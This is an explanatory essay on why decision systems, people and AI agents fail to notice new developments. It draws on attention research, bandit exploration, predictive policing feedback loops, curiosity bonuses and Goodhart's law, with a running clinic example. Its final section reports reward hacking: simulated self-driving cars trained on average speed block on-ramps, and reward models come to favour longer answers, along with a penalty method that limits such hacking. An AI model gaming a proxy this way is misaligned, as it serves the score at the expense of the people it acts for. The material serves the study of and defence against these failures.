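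The main example is a patient who often takes a cold medicine. Suppose she is certain that she recovers quickly from 20% of untreated colds, but does not know how well the medicine works. In fact she recovers quickly from half her colds with or without it. She tracks her treated colds, correctly learns that half of them clear up quickly, and concludes that the medicine adds 30 percentage points. She could discover her mistake by tracking untreated colds, her own or a friend's, but she sees no reason to because she thinks she already knows how often they clear up quickly.

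Whether such an error lasts depends on a comparison of probabilities. For everything the person has noticed up to time *t*, written *n*ₜ, the framework compares its probability under her model π with its probability under an alternative λ, usually the truth:

P(*n*ₜ | π) / P(*n*ₜ | λ)

A model is attentionally unstable if there is a positive probability that this ratio falls towards zero as data accumulate. Otherwise it is attentionally stable. If the patient tracked 20 untreated colds and 10 cleared up quickly, that record would be about 87 times less likely under her belief than under the truth, and the gap would keep growing as she tracked more. But she tracks only treated colds, which fit her belief and the truth equally well, so her error is stable.

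A clinic manager who is certain that a list of 50 diagnoses is complete needs to know which diagnosis each patient received and how often the diagnoses were right. Once a patient has a diagnosis, the exact symptoms seem to have no further use, but they are the part of the record that can show a diagnosis is missing from the list.

However, attentional stability is a property of the long run, and an illness that doubles every week eventually shows up in the tracked numbers. By week 7, it adds 256 visits to the usual 400 or so for influenza-like illness. Channeled attention therefore explains a delay in noticing a growing development better than a permanent failure to notice it. The length of the delay depends partly on what else the manager believes. A manager who thinks influenza seasons vary a lot can attribute the surge to a bad season. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe a seller whose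 mistaken view of demand survives because she believes that demand fluctuates, and who would discover her mistake if someone told her that it does not. A laboratory report that little influenza virus is circulating could likewise reveal the manager's mistake.

The psychological evidence for this kind of blindness is strong, although much of it concerns single objects. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), in which people counting basketball passes in a film often failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit cross the court. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues (2013), many experienced radiologists looking for lung nodules missed an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, even when eye-tracking showed that they had looked straight at it. Early cases of a new illness may each look ordinary, and the anomaly may appear only when someone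 counts them.

People are also more likely to notice something unexpected if it resembles what they are looking for. In one study, people were much more likely to notice an unexpected black circle if they had been watching for circles or black objects than if they had been watching for squares or white ones (Most et al., 2005). The new illness resembles influenza, which may draw a doctor's attention to the chart but also provides a ready explanation for what the chart shows.

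### Why omissions outlast unnecessary detail

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues ask which errors can last whatever a person is trying to achieve. The table applies their classification to the clinics.

| Error in the model | Example | Can it last whatever the managers' aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about a false answer | Managers are sure a treatment works and never reconsider it | Yes |
| A missing outcome | The list lacks an illness that exists | Yes |
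| A missing signal | Managers think travel history predicts nothing | Yes |
| The right outcomes with wrong, uncertain probabilities | Managers think a test misses either 5% or 10% of cases, but it misses 30% | No |
| An outcome that never occurs | The list includes an illness that does not exist | No |
| A signal that predicts nothing | Managers think birth month matters but are unsure how much | No |

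People who include an unnecessary variable have a reason to track it, and tracking it produces evidence that it is unnecessary. If the clinics list an illness that does not exist, anyone who needs to know how common it is will find that the category stays empty, but if they leave out an illness that does exist, there is no category to check. "No" in the table means only that some aims would expose the error, since an unnecessary category can survive if nobody needs to know how often doctors use it.

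A larger error can therefore last longer than a smaller one. If the patient is certain that untreated colds never clear up quickly, she has no reason to watch them. Suppose she instead thinks the chance is either one in eight or one in four. This is closer to the true chance of one in two, but in some situations she will need to find out which of her figures is right. She will then start counting quick recoveries and discover that both are wrong.

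The proofs behind the classification cover stationary settings, in which the available choices and the probabilities stay the same. An emerging illness violates that condition. The classification is therefore better at explaining why an incomplete list persists for years before the illness arrives than at predicting how long the list persists afterwards.

A harmful error may also go unnoticed. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that for every false model in their framework, there is some set of choices and payoffs under which people keep believing the model even though it reduces their payoffs. Once people have decided that certain data are useless, the true value of those data no longer affects whether they look. Conversely, people may discover a harmless error because they have some other reason to keep track of everything.

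People who ignore one factor may also attribute its effects to another. In Schwartzstein's example, everyone is friendly during recreation and unfriendly at work. A student notices people's occupations but not the setting, and meets professors mostly at work. He comes to expect friendliness from 29% of professors and 62% of other people, although occupation makes no difference once the setting is known. The clinics could similarly conclude that this year's influenza is unusually severe, because deaths from the new illness are being counted as influenza deaths.

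Schwartzstein also considers a person whose spare attention varies randomly. This person sometimes notices a neglected factor and eventually learns to attend to it. The speed of learning depends on how hard it is to explain events without that factor, so a person can be badly biased and still learn very slowly. In the clinics, a plausible explanation based on severe influenza could therefore delay discovery even while patients die.

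### Accidental discovery and delegation

Under channeled attention, people discover errors when data they collected for another purpose contradict their model, which Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call incidental learning. One of their examples is a bagel seller who can charge a low or a high price and adds up her profits for tax purposes. If she is wrong about demand at the price she charges, her profits will differ from what she expects, and she will notice. If she underestimates demand at the other price, her profits will match her expectations even though she could be earning more. The example draws on a real seller studied by Steven Levitt, who found evidence in the seller's own records that he persistently set poor prices.

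Uncertainty helps people notice mistaken beliefs because it gives them a reason to look. A seller who does not know whether demand is strong or weak has to track sales at both prices and may find that her beliefs about both are wrong. If someone correctly tells her that demand is weak, she no longer needs to track them. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Esponda and colleagues (2022) that fits this prediction. Participants who had to learn certain facts from experience were more likely to correct a common statistical mistake than those who were given the facts at the start.

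The same reasoning explains why outsiders catch mistakes. An outsider may test an alternative that insiders already know is false, and discover in the process that the insiders' own model is false too. A visiting doctor who wonders whether the clinics have a food-poisoning outbreak might review the charts, rule it out, and find the rare combination.

Delegation has the opposite effect. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues prove that if people can hand each decision to an assistant or algorithm that does exactly what they think best, any false model has a stable attentional strategy, which is to notice only that the decisions are delegated. Their example is a ride-hailing firm whose customers react much more strongly to a price rise from $14.99 to $15.00 than to other one-cent rises. The firm's algorithm is based on a model in which demand changes smoothly with price. Managers who set prices by hand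 would have to study demand and might notice the jump, but managers who accept the algorithm's prices have no need to study it.

In the clinics, a doctor who chose the provisional diagnoses would have to read the symptoms, and might remember seeing the same odd combination the day before. With a triage system, the doctor no longer has to read them. Archiving the charts does not restore the lost chance to notice the repetition, because in the model an error that is stable without an archive remains stable with one. People can consult the archive at any time, but they do so only to answer questions they already consider useful.

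These results show only that an error can persist under delegation. They depend on minimal strategies, which Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues acknowledge may require an implausible ability to ignore things. A doctor who reads charts out of curiosity follows a different strategy and can still find the illness.

### The seaweed farmers

Hanna and colleagues tested a related theory on seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces, or pods, and attach them to lines in shallow water. They harvest the crop after about five weeks, so they have many chances each year to see what works.

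In the theory behind the study, a farmer starts with a belief about how likely each aspect of farming is to matter, and attending to any aspect takes effort. Suppose he gives pod size a 2% chance of mattering, expects a gain of 10 if it does, and values the effort of tracking it at 1. The expected gain is only 0.2, so he ignores pod size, cuts pods of many sizes without choosing them, and does not remember which sizes he used. He would do the same if the true gain were 1,000, because he never sees the evidence. Hanna and colleagues prove that the resulting losses have no upper limit, however little effort attention takes.

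The farmers knew that pods have a size, just as nineteenth-century doctors who dismissed handwashing had heard of the idea, so this is not the unawareness that Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini studied.

The researchers surveyed 489 farmers, who had grown seaweed for about 18 years on average. When asked, 86% could not give the typical size of their own pods, and 87% would not guess the best size. Only 1% could not give the distance between their lines. Pod size also varied much more between farmers than spacing did.

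The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 randomly chosen farmers. For 65 of them, the farmer cut pods as usual, and the team sorted the pods by size and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, the team tested a wider range of sizes and also compared two distances between pods. The farmers helped with or watched the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they saw all the raw results.

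In the first group, the median farmer could expect to earn about 7% more by always using the best of the sizes he already cut. In the second group, farmers could expect to earn about 38% more by moving from their usual size to the best one tested. These predictions are based on trial yields and assume that prices stay the same and farmers change nothing else. The farmers did track spacing, and for 80% of them the usual distance of about 15 centimetres was already the better of the two tested.

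Taking part in the trials did not significantly change farming methods. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of the results from his own plot and talked him through it. About two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing a technique was 16 percentage points higher than a control group's results would predict. Pods in both groups had shrunk since the first survey, but those of the trial farmers had shrunk by about 7 grams less, from a starting average of about 106 grams.

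The evidence that farmers were not paying attention to pod size is stronger than the evidence that the tables corrected this. The 7-gram difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level when the analysis controls for differences between individual farmers. But the change after the tables differs clearly from the change after the trials alone, with a *p*-value of 0.003 in the main analysis. Average size is also a poor measure of the tables' effect, since they advised some farmers to use larger pods and others to use smaller ones.

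Another possible explanation for the timing is that some farmers waited for the results because the researchers had told them before the trials that they would receive them. The visit may also have persuaded some farmers by giving them advice, not only by pointing out data they had overlooked.

Farmers could work with pods for 18 years without learning the effect of pod size, even though pod size was not new and its effect was already large enough to measure. This matters for early detection because a new development gives people far less time to learn, although it may also surprise them in ways that pod size did not.

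### Agents that model only what affects value

Artificial agents face a similar choice when they learn a model of their environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Some agents also learn a model that predicts the next state of the world and the reward after each action, and use it to plan. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) argues that an agent with limited capacity should learn a model that is accurate about what planning requires, rather than trying to make all its predictions as accurate as possible.

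Planning uses a value function *v*, which gives each state a number, typically the total reward the agent expects from there on. The Bellman operator for a policy π updates the value of a state *s* by averaging over the possible actions *A* and next states *S*′:

T_π[*v*](*s*) = E[*r*(*s*, *A*) + γ*v*(*S*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward and γ is a discount on later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

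Suppose the triage agent sends home a patient with influenza-like symptoms. The patient has a 79% chance of recovering from influenza, a 1% chance of recovering from the new illness, and a 20% chance of having to return. The agent's value function assigns 10 points to either recovery and 0 to a return visit, so the expected value is 8. A model that omits the new illness and gives the patient an 80% chance of recovering from influenza also yields 8. If there is no immediate reward or discount, the two models are value equivalent here, and the agent can use the simpler one without losing anything by its own measure.

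A second value function can distinguish them. If it assigns −50 points to a case of the new illness because the illness may spread, the true average is 7.4, while the simpler model still gives 8.

Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. They also show that, for an environment with |*S*| states, |*A*| actions and known rewards, the set has at most |*S*|(|*S*||*A*| − *mk*) dimensions. Here *m* is the number of policies and *k* is the number of value functions, counting only those that add something independent of the rest. With 10 states, 3 actions, 3 policies and 5 functions, up to 150 dimensions remain. Roughly speaking, the model's predictions could be wrong in as many as 150 independent ways without affecting any of the specified updates. With 10 functions, the limit falls to zero, which leaves only the true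 model.

Adding a function that is a weighted sum of existing ones does not reduce the set. If managers add such a measure to the dashboard, the agent has no more reason than before to distinguish the new illness from influenza.

There are good reasons to accept this loss of detail. Grimm and colleagues show that when the available models are too simple to describe everything, the one that best fits the observed transitions may give wrong value updates even though another would give correct ones. They argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of several systems, including MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In a game with fixed rules, a detail that does not affect the value of any position is unlikely to become important later, but this cannot be assumed in a clinic.

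Value equivalence allows an agent to discard details but does not require it to. What a trained agent keeps depends on its data, capacity and training method. Because it may have discarded some details, a perfect score on value updates is not evidence that its model represents everything in its environment.

### What language models keep and what they use

Large language models start with a much broader objective. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge and varied collection. Distinguishing between two illnesses helps with that task whenever people write about them differently, even if the distinction has no effect on a clinic's score. In this respect, pretraining resembles adding many value functions, although the mathematics of value equivalence does not carry over directly. A pretrained model can therefore start a narrow task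 with a lot of knowledge that the task would never have taught it.

But a system may fail to use information it has. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) study cases in which a language model follows a complex procedure and then fails to report a value it computed moments earlier, even though the correct value is still in its context, the text available to it while it answers. In tasks with long contexts and a known set of possible answers, they trace many of these errors to the final step, where the model either doesn't switch to giving an answer or gives the wrong one.

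This finding weakens the assumption that a model will use a warning sign just because the sign is in its context. It does not show that models overlook unexpected information, because the models were explicitly asked for the missing value. The radiologists who missed the gorilla, by contrast, had not been asked to look for one.

A direct test would place an unexpected but relevant fact in material that an agent has to read for another purpose. For example, the agent might check the billing codes on 200 charts, five of which share the rare symptom combination. In one version of the test the instructions would cover only billing, and in the other they would also include a question about unusual symptoms. An agent that reports the cluster only in the second version can recognise it but does not look for it unprompted. An agent that fails in both versions may lack the medical knowledge or may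 have trouble retrieving details from a long text, as the models did in Karim and colleagues' tasks.

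## How a system's own choices keep new evidence from reaching it

Paying attention to evidence helps only if someone has collected it. When a system learns from the results of its own decisions, those decisions also determine what evidence it gets. If the clinics send a patient home without a laboratory test, they never learn what the test would have found.

### Exploitation and exploration

Exploitation means choosing the option that has done best so far, and exploration means trying other options to learn more about them. The standard model of the trade-off between them is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player chooses one of several options each round and sees only that option's payoff. Garivier and Moulines (2008) explain in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* that a player who never explores may miss the best option, while one who explores too often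 gives up payoffs.

A system that has settled on one option has plenty of recent evidence about it and almost none about the rest. Suppose it tries an abandoned option in 1% of rounds and needs 20 new samples to detect that the option has improved. Collecting them takes about 2,000 rounds (20/0.01). At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 20,000 rounds. A system that never explores collects no new samples of the abandoned option, so it never detects the improvement.

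In the clinics, suppose laboratory panels on patients with influenza-like symptoms have nearly always confirmed influenza, so the triage system now orders them for a random 1% of these patients, or about four in an ordinary week. If the clinics need panels from 20 patients with the new illness to recognise it, they can expect to have them by the end of week 9, after about 2,000 cases. They could expect to have them by week 6 if they tested 10% of patients, and by week 3 if they tested everyone. Because cases double every week, each tenfold increase in testing shortens the delay by only about three weeks.

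Exploration has a price in every round. If the abandoned option is worse by Δ on average, trying it in a share ε of rounds costs εΔ per round. But if a change then makes it better by δ, the system loses about δ per round until it notices. With *n* samples needed and one change in *T* rounds, the total loss is roughly:

εΔ*T* + *n*δ/ε

The exploration rate that minimises the combined loss from exploration and delay is √(*n*δ/(Δ*T*)). With *n* = 20 samples, equal gaps of δ = Δ = 0.1 and a change every *T* = 200,000 rounds, the best rate is 1%, and exploration and delay each account for a loss of 200 points. If a change comes every 2,000 rounds instead, the best rate is 10%.

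The calculation requires designers to know how often changes come and how large they are, which they can't know for a new kind of development. It also measures δ in points on the proxy. If the proxy gives the development no weight, δ is zero, and the best exploration rate by the system's own measure is also zero. Anyone who wants the evidence for another purpose has to budget for it separately.

### Payoffs that change

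Researchers measure a bandit algorithm by its regret, the expected difference between its total reward and the reward from choosing the best option in every round. When the options' rewards don't change over time, the regret of good algorithms grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, *T*.

One such algorithm, UCB-1, gives each option a score and picks the highest. The score is the option's average payoff so far plus a margin proportional to √(log *t*/*N*), where *t* is the current round and *N* is the number of times the algorithm has tried the option. The margin of a neglected option therefore grows, but very slowly, until the algorithm tries that option again.

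Garivier and Moulines prove that this efficiency makes the algorithm vulnerable to change. In their setting, one inferior option becomes the best for a while and then reverts. If an algorithm has regret *R* over *T* rounds when nothing changes, its average regret over the possible times of the change is at least a constant times *T*/*R*. The less an algorithm explores when nothing is changing, the longer it can take to detect a change. Ignoring constants, an algorithm with regret of log *T* over a million rounds has regret of about 14 without a change and an average of at least about 72,000 with one. An algorithm can at best keep regret to about √*T*, or 1,000, in both cases.

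Garivier and Moulines study two algorithms that come close to this compromise. Discounted UCB gives older rewards less weight, and sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent rounds. With the right settings, the regret of sliding-window UCB is at most of order √(Υ*T* log *T*), where Υ is the number of changes. Choosing those settings requires knowing roughly how many changes to expect. If changes keep arriving at a constant rate, the guarantee allows regret to grow in proportion to *T*, so the algorithm may keep losing reward because of them indefinitely.

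In one simulation, the first option gave a reward half the time throughout 10,000 rounds. The third gave a reward 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it did so 90% of the time. UCB-1 detected the improvement quickly, because it had tried the third option so little that its uncertainty margin was still wide. But it took very long to return to the first option afterwards, because an option with 2,000 plays at an average of 0.9 needs another 8,000 plays at 0.4 before its average falls to 0.5. The two forgetting algorithms adapted much faster.

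Few developments arrive as a single jump. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) limits the total payoff drift, *V*, instead of the number of changes. With *K* options and *T* rounds, the lowest worst-case regret is then of order (*KV*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3). For two options, a total drift of 1 and a million rounds, this is about 12,600 before constants, while √*T* is 1,000. The bound for discounted UCB has an extra factor of log *T* because discounting never discards old data completely.

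Language-model agents can also stop exploring too early. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested models from Google's Gemma 2 family on bandits and other simple tasks. The models tended to commit to the best option they had seen and leave others untried, and they sometimes described a better strategy than the one they followed. Training them further with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made them explore more. These were small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of 2026. The bandits' payoffs also stayed fixed, so the tests show whether a model tries each option once, but not whether it returns to one that has since improved.

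### The hot stove effect

Learning from experience can be biased against an option even when its payoffs never change. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* traces the name to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

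People who overestimate an option choose it again and discover their mistake, but people who underestimate it drop it and learn nothing more. The resulting bias is strongest against options with variable payoffs, because they are more likely to produce a very bad early result. Denrell and March find the same bias against new options.

Suppose a programme that searches for unknown illnesses finds something valuable in one year out of twenty. A three-year trial has an 86% chance of finding nothing valuable. If managers cancel the programme after such a trial, they will not see the later discovery that would have justified its cost, and their records will make the cancellation look correct.

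The bias can arise even if no one abandons an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an option whose payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. The expected average of all the samples is −0.141, and the average is below zero 58.7% of the time.

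The learner's estimates are biased even though it calculates every average correctly. If the first two samples average +1, ten more samples reduce the expected final average to 1/6. If they average −1, one more sample raises it only to −2/3. Low early averages therefore keep more weight than high ones. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation, so with a standard deviation of 5 the expected average is −0.705. The bias disappears as samples accumulate.

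Bayesian learners, who take sample size into account, avoid the bias on average. But Denrell proves that most of them still end up with an estimate below the true average for options of that kind if beliefs and payoffs are both normally distributed and learners sample more when their first impression is better. A minority overestimate that average by enough to offset the others' underestimates.

According to Denrell and March, slower adaptation, less precise adaptation and less reliable memory all reduce the bias, but they also make people persist longer with options that really are poor. A manager who keeps every disappointing programme will keep many poor ones along with the few that are valuable.

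Seeing the results of options one did not choose should help more directly, and *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* lists such feedback among the factors that affect the hot stove effect. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022) tested this feedback on 525 people, who chose 100 times between a safe 250 points and a gamble for 500 points or nothing. The chance of winning the gamble rose steadily from 1% to 100% for some participants and fell from 100% to 1% for others.

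In both conditions the gamble was the better choice for half of the experiment. Participants chose it 55% of the time when it was getting worse but only 35% of the time when it was getting better. When it was getting better, they stayed with the safe option well after the gamble had become the better choice, even if they saw the results of both options every time, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. People who relied more on recent results adapted better in both directions, which fits the success of the forgetting algorithms. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis use simulated learners that attend to only some features of what they see to show that a similar trap can arise from attention alone.

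### Records of chosen cases only

A bank learns whether borrowers repay only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Their records therefore contain no outcomes for the people they turned away. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the consequences of this gap for software that sends police patrols to areas with many recorded crimes.

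One model of police patrols uses an urn of balls, each labelled A or B for one of two areas. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that area and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball with the same label. Patrols therefore tend to go where past patrols found crime, and an area that nobody patrols adds nothing to the record.

If the two areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball for each, the long-run share of patrols in area A is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The police never learn that the rates are equal. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the share of patrols in B approaches 100%.

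This second result describes a limit that the urn may take an extremely long time to reach. The number of A balls grows roughly as the 10/11th power of the number of B balls, so the number of B balls would have to grow about a hundred-billion-fold for the ratio of A to B to fall tenfold. The direction of the error matters in practice, but crime rates this close are unlikely to produce total neglect within a few years.

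Larger differences have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues simulated pairs of areas in Oakland, California, using police records for the starting numbers and estimates of drug use for the true crime rates. They also gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of being removed per round, to imitate limited memory. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent to the area with the most recorded crime moved towards 100%, although the correct share was 56.7% in one pair and 61.0% in the other. These figures come from a model, so they don't measure what police in Oakland did.

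Crimes that residents report reduce the error because they reach the record no matter where the police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight and both match the true rates, the formula in the paper gives a long-run share of about 66%, when the correct share is 61%. These reports also help with early detection because they can reveal a change in an area without patrols. But residents may report some crimes much less than others, and reporting may be much lower in some areas than in others.

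Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the discovered crimes to correct the record. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the software discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in area B. Each area then contributes to the record in proportion to its crime rate. In simulations, this brought the urn close to the correct shares, and it also worked on the data given to PredPol, a commercial policing program.

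The correction removes the bias but does not shorten the delay. If 99% of patrols go to area A, the software keeps discoveries from only about 2% of all patrols, half of them in each area. If no patrols go to area B, the software has no discoveries from there to correct. The method also assumes that discovered crimes match the true rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail if they don't.

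### Curiosity bonuses

Random exploration spends as much effort on familiar options as on unfamiliar ones. A curiosity bonus is an addition to an agent's reward for reaching situations it cannot yet predict or recognise. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, developed a well-known version based on prediction error:

1. The agent observes its situation and chooses an action.
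2. A learned model predicts a numerical summary of what the agent will observe next.
3. The agent acts, and the program compares the prediction with the actual result.
4. The program adds the squared error, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the agent's reward.
5. The model trains on the result, so the same event earns a smaller bonus next time.

Giving an agent a bonus for prediction error works well if errors shrink with experience, but some events remain unpredictable. Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin and observe 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Once the agent can predict everything else, tossing the coin will always give the largest bonus. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that stays in front of a television showing random images.

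Pathak and colleagues reduce the problem by training the summary to keep only what helps identify the agent's own action. The agent then tends to ignore noise it cannot influence, such as leaves moving in the wind, although it can still get stuck watching a television if it controls the remote. This solution has a serious drawback for early detection, because the summary could also leave out a new illness, which does not depend on what the triage system does.

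*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to reward an agent for finding unfamiliar observations. A second neural network learns to reproduce the output of a first, whose random weights never change, for each observation the agent makes. The agent's bonus is the second network's remaining error, which is usually large for unfamiliar observations because the network hasn't trained on them. The bonus doesn't depend on predicting what happens next, so the bonus for watching a coin being tossed fades after a few tosses, once heads and tails are both familiar. A screen that keeps showing new images could still attract the agent, because each image is a new observation.

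This bonus measures whether an observation is unfamiliar, not how often it occurs. The clinics already see the rare symptom combination about once a week, so a second network trained on their records might reproduce the fixed network's output for it quite well. When the count rises from one case a week to five, the extra patients would give the second network more training examples and reduce the bonus further. This kind of bonus is better suited to finding something that has never appeared than to detecting that something rare has become more common.

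### Searching for novelty alone

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested a more radical method, novelty search, which ignores the objective while searching. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In the ordinary version, robots that finished closer to the goal were more likely to reproduce. In novelty search, a robot scored higher the further it finished from its 15 nearest neighbours, which could include earlier robots kept in an archive.

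The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, so a robot must first move away from the goal to reach it. Each run in the two enclosed mazes had up to 250,000 trials of individual robots.

| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs succeeded | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

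In the hard maze, following the objective was no better than selecting robots at random. In the medium maze, it took about three times as many trials as novelty search on average. Novelty search also evolved two-legged walkers that travelled farther, averaging 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for evolution that selected for distance.

Removing two walls nearly eliminated the advantage. Robots could then reach new positions by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Lehman and Stanley also expect difficulties in tasks such as classifying patterns, where nothing like walls or physics limits what counts as different behaviour. Because the search does not use the objective, it will not necessarily improve a solution once it finds one. They suggest using an objective afterwards to refine the results, or rewarding novelty and performance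 together.

How a system measures novelty also matters. A robot's final position is a suitable measure in a maze, where the aim is to reach a place. When Lehman and Stanley used only each robot's distance from the goal, robots in quite different places could look the same, and success in the hard maze fell to 11 of 40 runs.

Novelty search also does not reward a robot for returning to a place already in the archive, even if something there has changed. In 40 further runs, Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to 250 entries, overwriting the oldest, and all 40 runs solved the hard maze. A limited archive might let a search rediscover places whose entries had been overwritten, much as a sliding window lets a bandit algorithm try an old option again. But the maze never changed, so the experiment could not show how soon such a search would detect a change.

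## How a proxy loses its link to the target while the score stays high

Even a system that explores widely and keeps full records uses its proxy to evaluate what it finds. If a new development breaks the link between the proxy and the target, the score may stay high while results on the target get worse.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation can break the link, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

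Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best, because other things matter too. In the simplest model, the proxy is the target plus random error. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and equal variance, a candidate who scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 and an expected error of 2. A higher score still predicts a better candidate, so choosing by score isn't harmful, but the chosen candidate will on average be worse than the score suggests.

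Optimising a proxy can become harmful if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, the candidates with the highest scores tend to have lower true values than those scoring just below them. A development that occasionally causes very large errors could therefore do more damage than one that makes every measurement slightly less precise.

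In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and target holds under ordinary conditions but fails under extreme ones. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. An engineer who learned in ordinary weather how readings relate to damage would then underestimate the damage from a storm that strong.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an action taken to raise the proxy does not affect the target as their past correlation suggested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen with a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers in place of human raters. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the reward model may learn to favour length. Training the language model to score higher then produces longer answers that are no better.

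Adversarial Goodhart involves other people or agents with their own goals. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant say may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

| Form | How it could arise in the clinics | Can a new development cause it while the system stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A faulty batch of laboratory tests adds random errors to the record of which diagnoses were right | Yes |
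| Extremal | An unknown illness arrives, and a good record on routine diagnoses no longer means that patients are doing well | Yes |
| Causal | Managers reward doctors for confirming the system's first diagnosis, so the score rises without better care | No, because the managers have to act |
| Adversarial | Patients learn from a new website which symptoms will get them a sick note | Yes |

The "yes" answers stretch the definitions a little. Manheim and Garrabrant speak of a Goodhart effect only when optimisation causes the breakdown, and in their extremal form, selection pushes the system into unfamiliar conditions. A new illness creates unfamiliar conditions without any such selection. The managers end up with the same misleading score, but the remedy may differ. Optimising less can help when optimisation caused the problem, but it does little when the world changed by itself.

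### Staying close to familiar behaviour

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns the idea of optimising less into a method with a guarantee. Designers usually pick a measure that correlates with the true reward under the ordinary behaviour they have in mind, which the paper calls the base policy. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a measure that has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

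One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive as people normally do, a higher average speed goes with less commuting time. But when researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps to keep highway traffic flowing. Average speed rose, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block ramps this way, so the correlation measured under normal driving did not reflect this behaviour.

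The guarantee limits how much of a gain in the proxy can be false:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of the standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. Each situation has a ratio, which is how often the new policy meets it divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of this ratio over the situations the new policy meets, minus one.

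The formula holds because any proxy can be split into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it under the base policy. A policy at divergence χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² standard deviations, so any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

Suppose *r* is 0.9 and the proxy has risen by 0.8 standard deviations. If the new policy meets only half of the base policy's situations, each twice as often, χ² is 1 and the true reward has risen by at least 0.40. If it meets only a fifth of them, each five times as often, χ² is 4 and the lower limit is −0.08, so the true reward may have fallen.

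Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy during training. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
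| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all four environments. In the pandemic simulation, however, it achieved only about a ninth of the improvement from training on the true reward. The results also use the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer who cannot observe the true reward would find hard to identify.

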